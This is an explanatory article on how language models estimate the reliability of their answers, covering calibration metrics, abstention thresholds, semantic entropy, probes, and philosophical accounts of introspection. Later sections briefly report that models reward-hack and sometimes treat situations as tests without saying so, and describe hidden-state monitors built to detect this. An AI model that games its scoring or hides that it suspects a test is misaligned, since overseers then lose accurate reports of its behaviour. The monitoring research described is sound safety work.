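# Machine introspection without awareness: how AI systems assess the reliability of their own outputs

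## Monitoring, control and how reliability is measured

An AI system can measure how likely its own output is to be wrong. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and also produce a number for how much to trust the answer. If the number is low, the system may decline the question, try again or search the web. This process of measuring the reliability of an output and using the result to decide what to do next is a self-assessment loop.

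Engineers build such loops to reduce confident errors. The loops also interest philosophers and psychologists because people do something that looks similar. A person who feels unsure of a name and checks it is monitoring and controlling their own thinking, which psychologists call metacognition. The person usually also experiences the doubt consciously, but engineers can build the machine version without assuming any such experience. It is disputed whether the machine version is still a kind of introspection, in which a system represents its own internal states.

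### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Random sampling can produce different answers to the same question on different runs. The model's output consistency is the degree to which those answers concentrate on one.

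The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens. If $q_1$ is the probability that the network gave to the first token after reading the question, $q_2$ the probability that it gave to the second after reading the question and the first token, and so on, then

$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of each token's probability, called its log-probability, because sums are easier to handle than products of many small numbers. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.72. Long answers get small products whatever their quality, so researchers often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens, which here gives about 0.85. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is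 the only confidence signal that exists for every answer without anyone having to ask for it. However, it is the probability of a string of words, not the probability that a claim is true. "Paris" and "It is Paris" share the available probability even though they give the same answer. A model can also report a number when a user asks for one ("I am 80% sure"), but this stated confidence may not match the token probabilities.

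A language model computes next-token probabilities from the input text through many layers. The numbers inside the network at a given layer and token are its hidden state there. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from hidden states. Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states during the computation to push the output in a chosen direction. Patching means copying hidden states from one run into another to find out which ones affect the output. Steering and patching can show that information in the hidden states affects the output, while a probe can show only that the information is present.

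Many current models write a passage of reasoning before giving a final answer. The passage consists of ordinary tokens, which the network reads back as it continues, so a written doubt ("this date looks wrong") can affect everything after it.

### The object level and the meta level

Since about 2023, many papers have applied the word "metacognition" to language models, often to mean any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of this work by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition. The older usage in psychology is stricter and separates two abilities, monitoring and control, that can fail independently.

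The distinction between monitoring and control comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object level, where learning or remembering happens, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level, which updates its model. In control, the meta level changes the object level by starting, continuing or stopping an activity. Nelson and Narens compared the arrangement to a telephone handset, with monitoring as the listening end and control as the speaking end. Speaking into a handset gives the speaker no information, and likewise control alone gives a system no information about its own state. Monitoring can also occur without control, as in their example of a time traveller who may watch history but not affect it.

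A student revising for an exam uses monitoring and control together. The student judges how well they have learned each item, compares that judgement with the level of mastery the exam will require, and stops studying when the judgement reaches that level. The student can follow this process correctly even when the judgement is wrong. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to study each item until they were sure of getting it completely right, but they later recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens treated people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own processes, and argued that even a distorted measurement can affect behaviour.

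People's willingness to give an answer can also change while their memory stays the same. People who had taken marijuana gave more wrong answers in recall tests but were just as likely to recall the right one. Nelson and Narens interpreted this as a change in the threshold for giving an answer.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the scheme to 20 language models. In five of the six groups of tasks, each model had to choose after every answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Cacioli then subtracted the withdrawal rate for right answers from the rate for wrong ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference averaged 39 percentage points. Five other models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers, although all its answers were correct in four of the five groups.

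Cacioli sees the keep-everything pattern as consistent with monitoring that lacks control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, since a model without any information about its errors would also keep everything. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need evidence beyond the model's choices, such as its token probabilities or hidden states. Each model took the test only once, so the smaller differences between models may be noise.

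### From monitoring and control to a loop

A thermostat is about the simplest device that combines monitoring and control. It repeatedly measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with a set point and switches the heating on if the reading is too low. A self-assessment loop follows the same steps, but it estimates the reliability of an answer and compares that estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is high enough, the system gives the answer. Otherwise, it may try again, look something up, or abstain, which means declining to answer.

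The comparison breaks down because a thermometer measures the air directly, while a language model has no direct measurement of whether its answer is correct. The correctness of a sentence about a Portuguese king, for example, depends on Portuguese history. The control loop therefore uses a proxy, a number that is available at the time and tends to be higher when answers are right. Checking many answers is the only way to establish how good the proxy is.

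Loops also differ in how long they take to close. Within one answer, a system can track token probabilities as it generates text and pause to run a search when one drops, or a model can retract a step in its written reasoning. Between attempts, the system scores a complete answer and, if the score is poor, discards it and samples another. Across training, developers use the measurement to adjust the network, for example by rewarding answers that score well. A faulty measurement matters most in training because it alters the network's weights and can affect every answer the model gives afterwards, rather than spoiling one answer in an ordinary conversation.

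### Calibration and discrimination

The quality of a confidence signal depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the observed frequency of correct answers. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

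$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

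Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. If it states a confidence of 0.7 for every answer, its calibration error is 0 because 70% of the answers are right. Its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. If it instead states 0.95 for each right answer and 0.85 for each wrong one, its AUROC is 1 because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Its calibration error, with one bin for each confidence value, is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29.

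| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for all ten answers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 for the seven right, 0.85 for the three wrong | 0.29 | 1 | 0.2185 |

The two models have almost the same Brier score, but for different reasons. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason with calibrated confidence, notes that the score breaks down into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The calibration term raises the score when confidence differs from accuracy. The resolution term lowers, and so improves, the score when confidence sorts answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The uncertainty term depends only on the overall share of right answers (here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). With a uniform confidence of 0.7, the calibration and resolution terms are both zero. With the split confidences, calibration adds 0.2185 and resolution subtracts 0.21,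 so the two nearly cancel. Readers therefore cannot tell from a Brier score alone which of the two models produced it.

A model can bring its expected calibration error close to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as with the uniform 0.7. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer the Brier score for this reason. Expected calibration error also depends on how the confidences are binned. If a single bin covers everything from 0.8 to 1, the error of the split confidences falls from 0.29 to 0.22, even though the answers are the same.

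Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores the size of the confidence numbers. Nelson and Narens cite an older judgement, from research on human confidence, that discrimination is more fundamental. There is a good argument for the older judgement. Someone who has marked a sample of the second model's answers can relabel 0.95 as 1 and 0.85 as 0, which makes the model perfect on both calibration and discrimination. No relabelling can improve the first model's discrimination, because its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong.

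But the repair needs answers to similar questions that have already been marked right or wrong. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models. When the relabelling was fitted on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied to another, PopQA, a system that answered only when its confidence was above 0.75 scored worse than one that never answered. Good discrimination is therefore most useful where somebody can check a sample of answers first, and elsewhere the raw confidence scores have to be accurate. Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine reports on recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration result in any, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included one.

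### When to abstain

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose *k* points and an abstention earn 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 with a penalty of 3 and 0.9 with a penalty of 9. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined had no penalty, and they blame this for much of the confident guessing in current models. They propose that test-setters state a threshold and its penalty in each question's instructions.

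The ten answers show how the rule depends on both the calibration and the discrimination of a confidence signal. With a penalty of 3, answering everything earns 7 points and loses 9. The model that states 0.7 throughout is below the threshold of 0.75, so it abstains every time and scores 0. The model with perfect discrimination states at least 0.85 throughout, so it answers everything and scores −2. A cut-off of 0.9 would have given it all 7 points, but it could not have identified that cut-off from its confidence scores alone.

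A separate program can compare the model's score with the threshold. In Moon's study, the models answered every question, then judged in a fresh conversation whether each answer was correct, and the program released only answers whose relabelled score passed the threshold. It released 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The decline alone doesn't show that the models judged their answers well, because raising the threshold can never release more answers.

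Moon also put the threshold in the prompt and let the models, which were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), decide whether to answer. When the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, they abstained on 91–93% of questions at all three thresholds, so the threshold had almost no effect. Moon reports that four frontier models in later tests by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

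Researchers agree on the mathematics of such feedback loops but disagree on how to interpret them. Some consider them a non-human kind of introspection that requires no awareness. Others compare models to people judging their own decisions, and think a model evaluates an answer by a process partly separate from the one that produced it. Sceptics argue that the loops are not self-knowledge, because they respond to how hard a question is or how a text reads, which an outside observer could judge just as well.

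## Signals that show how reliable an answer is

A self-assessment loop can act only on errors that its signal detects. Suppose someone asks a language model when King João IV of Portugal died, and the model correctly replies "He died in 1656". A program could judge the reply by its token probabilities, or ask the question several more times and check whether the answers agree. It could also ask the model how sure it is, or run a probe on the hidden states behind the answer. These methods differ in how much computation they need, and each misses errors that another may catch.

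### Token probabilities

Token probabilities cost almost nothing, because the network has to compute them to write the answer at all. A program can save the probability of each chosen token. It can also measure how widely the network spread its probability over the alternatives, which is the entropy of the distribution:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens have half each.

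Combining these numbers into one score for a whole answer is harder. Multiplying the probabilities penalises long answers, and the usual correction for length can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Take a sentence of 20 tokens in which the year has a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The length-adjusted probability of the sentence is still 0.93. A program could use the lowest token probability instead, but that may be low only because of a harmless choice of wording, such as between "died" and "passed away".

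Token probabilities also don't show whether a model doesn't know the answer or the question has several good answers, as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. A model asked to name a French river may split its probability between the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône, all of which are correct.

Written reasoning can make token probabilities even less informative. If a model has already written "so the king died in 1640", the token "1640" in its final answer will have a probability near 1, because the model is almost copying. That probability then measures how well the answer fits the reasoning, which may be wrong.

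Many companies keep their models' token probabilities and hidden states private. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore compares 24 methods that need only the text a model produces.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The simplest of these text-only methods is to ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears. The program has to count answers with the same meaning together, since "1656" and "He died in 1656" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, does this in three steps.

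1. The program samples several answers to the question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. A smaller language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same group if each one follows from the other. "He died in 1656 in Lisbon" implies "He died in 1656" but not the reverse, so a strict comparison keeps them apart.
3. The program computes the entropy of the groups, using the share of answers in each group as its probability.

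Suppose that seven of ten answers give 1656, two give 1654 and one gives 1683. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Semantic entropy for ten samples is highest when all ten answers have different meanings, at $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats. Unlike the share of the most common answer, semantic entropy depends on how the other answers divide. If the other three answers all gave different years, the most common answer's share would still be 70%, but the entropy would rise to 0.94 nats.

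Suppose the model answers 1640, the year João became king, all ten times. There is only one group, with a share of 1, so the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. Ten identical right answers would also score 0. Semantic entropy therefore misses a mistake that the model makes every time, although it can catch errors that vary from run to run, as guesses tend to. Such repeated mistakes do occur. Liu and colleagues cite work by Simhi and colleagues that found false answers with high certainty across models and tasks.

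The score also applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. In the example with three groups, it is 0.80 nats whether the model answered 1683 or 1656. SelfCheckGPT, a related method, avoids this by measuring how far the other samples support a given answer.

Repeated sampling takes more computation than reading token probabilities. Ten samples take roughly ten times as much as one, and comparing every pair of answers in both directions takes up to 90 further judgements by the smaller model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 methods, puts semantic entropy in the middle of three classes ranked by computation. Token probabilities are in the lowest class, and methods that require training are in the highest.

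Comparing meanings can go wrong too. Some methods measure general similarity between texts, which makes "He died in 1654" very close to "He died in 1656". Wang and Zhang found that methods which test whether answers imply or contradict each other usually separated right answers from wrong ones better, but on average by only one or two percentage points of AUROC.

### Asking the model

A model can also state its confidence in words or as a number, which adds only a few tokens to the answer. Wang and Zhang compared four ways of asking for this. In one, the model reasons about the question, answers it and adds a number. In another, it lists several candidate answers and divides a probability of 1 among them and "none of the above". Compared with adding a number, dividing the probability raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77 and cut the calibration error from 0.23 to 0.14. Wang and Zhang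 suggest that it makes the model compare alternatives instead of rating a single answer. Phrases such as "I am fairly sure", which a program converted into numbers, did worst, with an AUROC of 0.70.

Stated confidence can be unreliable because a model learns to express certainty from the same text and training as everything else, and it can sound confident when it is wrong. For example, the small model Qwen3-4B correctly answered 26% of the questions in HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.64. If its confidence was too high throughout, it averaged about 90%.

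Models can misjudge all their answers to particular kinds of question. Cacioli's tests of 20 models included six trick questions about made-up words. Seventeen models got all six wrong, chose to keep every answer and bet that every one was right.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes a method called P(True). The model receives the original question with a proposed answer, such as 1656, and judges whether the answer is true. A program then reads the probability of the token "True". This probability measures a judgement about the answer and does not depend on how the answer was worded. The method requires one more run of the network. Because the same network produces and checks the answer, a false belief that causes an error can also lead the network to approve it.

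Confidence may not be the best rating to ask a model for. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models completed 38 tasks and then rated seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task had taken and their ability to do it. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On average, the best rating for each model beat confidence by between 7 and 10 percentage points of AUROC. This comparison favors the new ratings, because the best of the seven was chosen after seeing the results and could not score below confidence, which was one of the seven. However, effort also improved predictions when added to confidence, and it was less over-optimistic. Effort worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence worked best on recall. The researchers do not claim that the ratings describe anything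 inside the model.

Asking a model about its own output takes little enough computation to do after every reply, because the system has already stored the network's intermediate results for the conversation and has to process only the new question and a short response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has used this method since June 2026 to look for misuse. After each reply, an instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involves harm. With Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This result covers harmful requests, not factual errors, which may be harder for a model to detect in its own text.

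### Probes on hidden states

A probe uses information that may never appear in the text. To train one for correctness, researchers collect many answers from a model, mark each as right or wrong, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the hidden states $h$ of right answers and close to 0 for those of wrong ones. Most of the cost comes before use, in marking the answers and obtaining access to the network. Once trained, a simple probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the hidden state, which is negligible beside the computation that produced it.

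A probe that runs at every token of a long text comes closest of these methods to continuous assessment. Its training examples need finer labels that mark which names, dates or claims are false. The program can then track the score while the model writes, and stop the text or start a search as soon as the score falls below a threshold. Sampling and P(True) normally have to wait for a complete answer. Token probabilities are also available during writing, but they fall at any unexpected word, whereas researchers can train a probe specifically on errors.

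Continuous scoring makes false alarms a serious problem. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens would raise about ten false alarms in a correct text of 1,000 tokens. Designers can reduce false alarms by adjusting the threshold to flag fewer tokens or by combining scores over a phrase, but both changes may let more errors through.

A probe may also learn a shortcut. If most wrong answers in its training set concern obscure people, it can score well by detecting obscurity but miss errors about famous people. Testing the probe on new subjects can reveal this. A probe cannot detect an error that leaves no trace in the hidden states, which may happen when a network has learned a common misconception in the same way as a fact. Because hidden states differ between networks, a new model generally needs a new probe.

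Developers have already used real-time probes for other problems. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, found a clear signal of this behaviour in the hidden states and built probes efficient enough to detect it at scale. This supports the idea that scoring a model as it works is practical, but the result may not extend to factual errors, which a model can make without any internal sign that something is wrong.

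### How the methods compare

Wang and Zhang ran their text-only methods on four models and three sets of open questions, using up to 500 questions from each set. Methods that needed repeated answers used five samples. A separate model, GPT-5.1, graded the answers against reference answers.

| Method | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning, asked once | 0.72 | 0.23 |
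| Confidence divided among candidates, asked once | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning, averaged over five samples | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Confidence divided among candidates, averaged over five samples | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Semantic entropy is not a probability, so Wang and Zhang had to convert it into one, which makes its calibration error harder to compare with the others. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and by that measure combining stated confidence with repeated sampling worked best. The combination uses both the model's judgement and the stability of its answers.

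The averages do not show that the better signal depended on the model. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen3-30B, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence asked once. For GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, stated confidence did better, with 0.79 compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. GPT-5-mini also did better with stated confidence on HotpotQA, while both Qwen models did better with semantic entropy on all three sets. One possible reason is that a stronger model correctly answers most of the questions on which a weaker one would guess. A larger share of its remaining errors may then be mistakes it repeats consistently, which sampling cannot detect. The experiment did not test this explanation.

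Taking more samples can make calibration worse. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.01. Averaging over five samples raised the error to 0.11. Wang and Zhang think a few stray answers pulled the confidence below the model's accuracy.

The tests by Ou and colleagues add token probabilities and P(True) to the comparison. When Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, answered TriviaQA questions without written reasoning, length-adjusted token probability had an AUROC of 0.71, semantic entropy 0.70, P(True) 0.65 and stated confidence 0.58. Token probability, which requires no extra sampling, did as well as semantic entropy, which requires repeated sampling. On programming problems, however, P(True) reached 0.70, while semantic entropy fell to 0.53, barely above chance. Much of the gap is probably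 because two correct programs can look very different and the model that compares meanings was trained on ordinary sentences.

On grade-school mathematics, 14 of the 16 signals had an AUROC below 0.5 for the same model. The model solved very few of these problems without written reasoning, so the figures are noisy, but they don't support using any of the signals for this kind of problem. Self-evaluation improved with size within both families of small models that Ou and colleagues tested, so a ranking of signals from a 1.7-billion-parameter model may not hold for the largest models.

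### Calibration and abstention in recent models

Abstention scores have been published for newer models, but most detailed calibration results are for older or smaller ones. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis reported October results on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which answered 48% correctly, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

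Judging by the published scores, these rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, not of all its answers, and the overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If so, Carbon answered about 5% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 37%. Opus 5.5, with an overall score of 48, got about 65% right and 17% wrong, and abstained on 17%.

Which model did better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, Opus 5.5 scores higher because it got more questions right. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Carbon leads 54 to 48. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon leads about 44 to 13.

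A low hallucination rate does not by itself show good self-assessment, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Argon had a lower rate than Carbon but also fewer right answers, which could reflect greater caution, less knowledge or both. A tester could separate these explanations by forcing the models to answer the questions they had declined and counting the right answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest accuracy on the test by mid-November, but accuracy does not measure how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

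Calibration varies widely with the questions, so a single calibration figure for a model is of little use unless you know which questions were asked. In Wang and Zhang's tests, the confidence that GPT-5-mini stated after reasoning had a calibration error of 0.05 on TriviaQA and 0.12 on the harder HotpotQA. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.32.

Cacioli also tested whether models seek help before answering. A correct direct answer earned full credit and a wrong one earned none. Asking for a hint halved the available credit, and declining to answer earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, although both had withdrawn wrong answers more often than right ones in the other tasks. Cacioli takes this as a sign that judging an answer afterwards and adjusting beforehand are separate abilities, but the scoring may offer a simpler explanation.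 Because a hint limited credit to half, answering directly was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit and GPT-5.4 earned 84%, so they must have been above that level on most questions.

### Whether the model or an outside monitor reads the signal

All of these signals are derived from what the network produces, but the network does not receive all of them as input. Its token probabilities go to the sampling procedure, which returns only the chosen token. If the sampler picks "1656" at a probability of 0.3, the network's next input is "1656", just as it would be at 0.99. Later steps can still use the hidden states from the earlier step, so related information may still affect what the model writes, including any confidence it states.

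With repeated sampling, each run has access only to the question, unless a program adds the other runs' answers to the prompt. The entropy of the answers describes the model's behaviour, but only the program computes it.

A model's stated confidence can be used by the model itself or only by others. If the model writes "I am only 60% sure" and continues, those words become part of its input and may lead it to check the date. If a program removes the number and sends it to a reviewer, the model never uses it. Anthropic's misuse check works largely in the second way, with Claude producing a priority score for human review. Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test gives some evidence of use by the model itself. Sonnet withdrew wrong answers more often than correct ones, so its choices must have depended on something related to error, though the test does not identify what.

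Probes normally examine a model from outside, as do tools that translate hidden states into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one such tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes a hidden state in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the assumption that another network can recover the hidden state only if the description contains information about it. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped them find cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

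A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of hidden states that produced poor readings. They describe the result as preliminary. Both tools help people inspect the model but don't give the model a new way to monitor its own work.

The need to monitor models' hidden states is growing because models can do more without writing their reasoning down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly.

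An outside signal can become part of a self-assessment loop. For example, a program may read a low score from a probe and prompt the model to search for the date again. Together, the program and the model then measure and correct their own output, even though the model receives only an instruction to search. Whether this counts as self-examination depends partly on whether the program is part of the system or only supervises it.

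## The view that a feedback loop counts as introspection without awareness

A self-assessment loop can work without any feeling of doubt, and several philosophers and AI researchers think it may still count as introspection. On their functional view, a process is introspective if it represents a system's own states and makes that information available for reports or for deciding what to do next. Whether the system also experiences those states is a separate question.

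### Accurate reports with the right cause

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a model's statement about itself counts as introspection if it correctly describes a state or mechanism inside the model and if that state or mechanism helped to cause the statement. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a model that wrote "I am unsure" after every answer would sometimes be right by luck, even though its uncertainty played no part in producing the words.

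Comșa and Shanahan give an example of failed introspection in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think that it was imitating the many human accounts of writing in its training text. They do accept as introspection a case in which a model judged from the style of its own sentence whether its sampling was set to be more or less random.

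They also suggest a case closer to self-assessment, in which a model measures the agreement among its own sampled answers and reports its uncertainty. If seven of ten answers to the question about King João IV give 1656, and the model reports that it gave the same year seven times out of ten, the report is accurate and has the right cause, so it counts as introspection. If the model instead reports a 70% chance of being right, the accuracy of that number depends on the historical facts as well as on the model. A model that answers 1640 every time can truthfully report perfect agreement, so its introspection would be faultless in this sense even though its answer is wrong.

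Comșa and Shanahan deliberately leave consciousness out of their definition of introspection. They write of "internal" rather than "mental" states because people commonly associate mental states with consciousness. In their view, research on people often conflates how a mental state feels with the thinking, often in several steps, that leads a person to report it. Their definition covers only the thinking.

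This view resembles one philosophical account of human psychology, in which people work out their own states much as they work out other people's, by interpreting what they do and say. A competing tradition holds that a mind is directly present to itself. Comșa and Shanahan apply the interpretive account to models without taking a side about people, so a model that draws conclusions from its own text can count as introspecting.

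### Introspection in other kinds of mind

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, ask what forms introspection could take in any mind, including those of animals, machines and aliens, whereas most theorists ask how it works in humans. Human senses are obviously not the only possible ones, since snakes sense infrared and bats navigate by echo. Unfamiliar kinds of introspection are harder to imagine, so people may mistake their own kind for the only one.

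Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection has three conditions. The process must be directed at the system's current mental states, it must represent them, and the system must be able to use the information to control what it is doing. For instance, someone who notices a strong temptation to start an argument can walk away. The system does not have to act on the information or recognise its states as mental. "Mental states" here include beliefs, perceptions and emotions, and any analogues of these that an AI system may have.

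The same loop can count as introspection under one definition but not the other. If a model's internal uncertainty makes it run a search without writing anything about being uncertain, this could count as introspection under Kammerer and Frankish's definition, but there is no report to assess under Comșa and Shanahan's. If a model instead accurately reports its uncertainty at the very end of its work, when it can no longer use the information, the report meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition but not Kammerer and Frankish's.

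To map the possibilities, Kammerer and Frankish imagine an engineer adding an introspective device to a simple mind. The engineer has to decide how directly the device registers the mind's states. A mercury thermometer responds directly to temperature, while a weather app shows it only after a long chain of steps. The device's output could resemble a belief, which combines with other beliefs in reasoning, or a bare sensation. The mind might be able to adjust the device, or it might have no control over it, as with many visual illusions in people.

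The engineer must also choose which states the device tells apart and how it describes them. The device could detect that two states differ without describing either. Something similar may happen in language models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models could detect an artificial disturbance of their hidden states even when they could not reliably identify the concept that the researchers had inserted. Finally, a mind could have one such device or many, coordinated or not.

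The reliability signals for language models differ widely on these dimensions. A probe uses the hidden states directly, but it produces only a number, and the model cannot change how the probe works. Agreement among repeated answers is indirect because it reflects the model's state only through the text the model produces. Stated confidence is a sentence that the model can reason with, and a new prompt can change how the model arrives at it. Experiments are needed to determine how directly stated confidence depends on anything inside the model.

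In *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, Dołęga applied the scheme to a 2010 design with two linked neural networks. One network identifies a stimulus, and the other compares the first network's input with its output and makes a high or low bet that the first network was right. Dołęga classifies this as indirect, because the bet depends on a comparison, and as inflexible, because the connections between the networks are fixed. The output is closer to a belief than to a sensation, since a bet expresses a degree of confidence. A second model, which treats introspection as detecting a signal in noise, came out as direct or indirect depending on which of its parts Dołęga considered, so the scheme can sort real designs only roughly.

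Kammerer and Frankish think that some artificial systems already have forms of introspection. Examples include programs that represent which internal resources are free or whether they have the knowledge for a task. They expect robots that care for people to need mental concepts close to human ones, while AI systems that communicate mostly with each other could develop quite different concepts. A system vulnerable to attack may benefit from several independent monitors of the same process, which would make its introspection much less unified than human introspection is usually thought to be.

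If someone insists that only conscious states are mental, Kammerer and Frankish would call states that play the same role without consciousness "mental*", call the monitoring of them "introspection*", and continue the same research. This reply does not depend on their belief that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, is an illusion. They give the same reply to anyone who thinks that introspection requires a concept of the self.

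The proposal offers little guidance on how to test for introspection. Browning and Veit, in *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, recommend giving animals several independent tests based on different assumptions. Any one result might have another explanation, but the same alternative is unlikely to explain them all. For AI systems, they suggest starting from the design and asking what kind of introspection would be useful for the machine's purpose. If every web search costs money, for example, a system would benefit from estimating when its answer is likely to be wrong.

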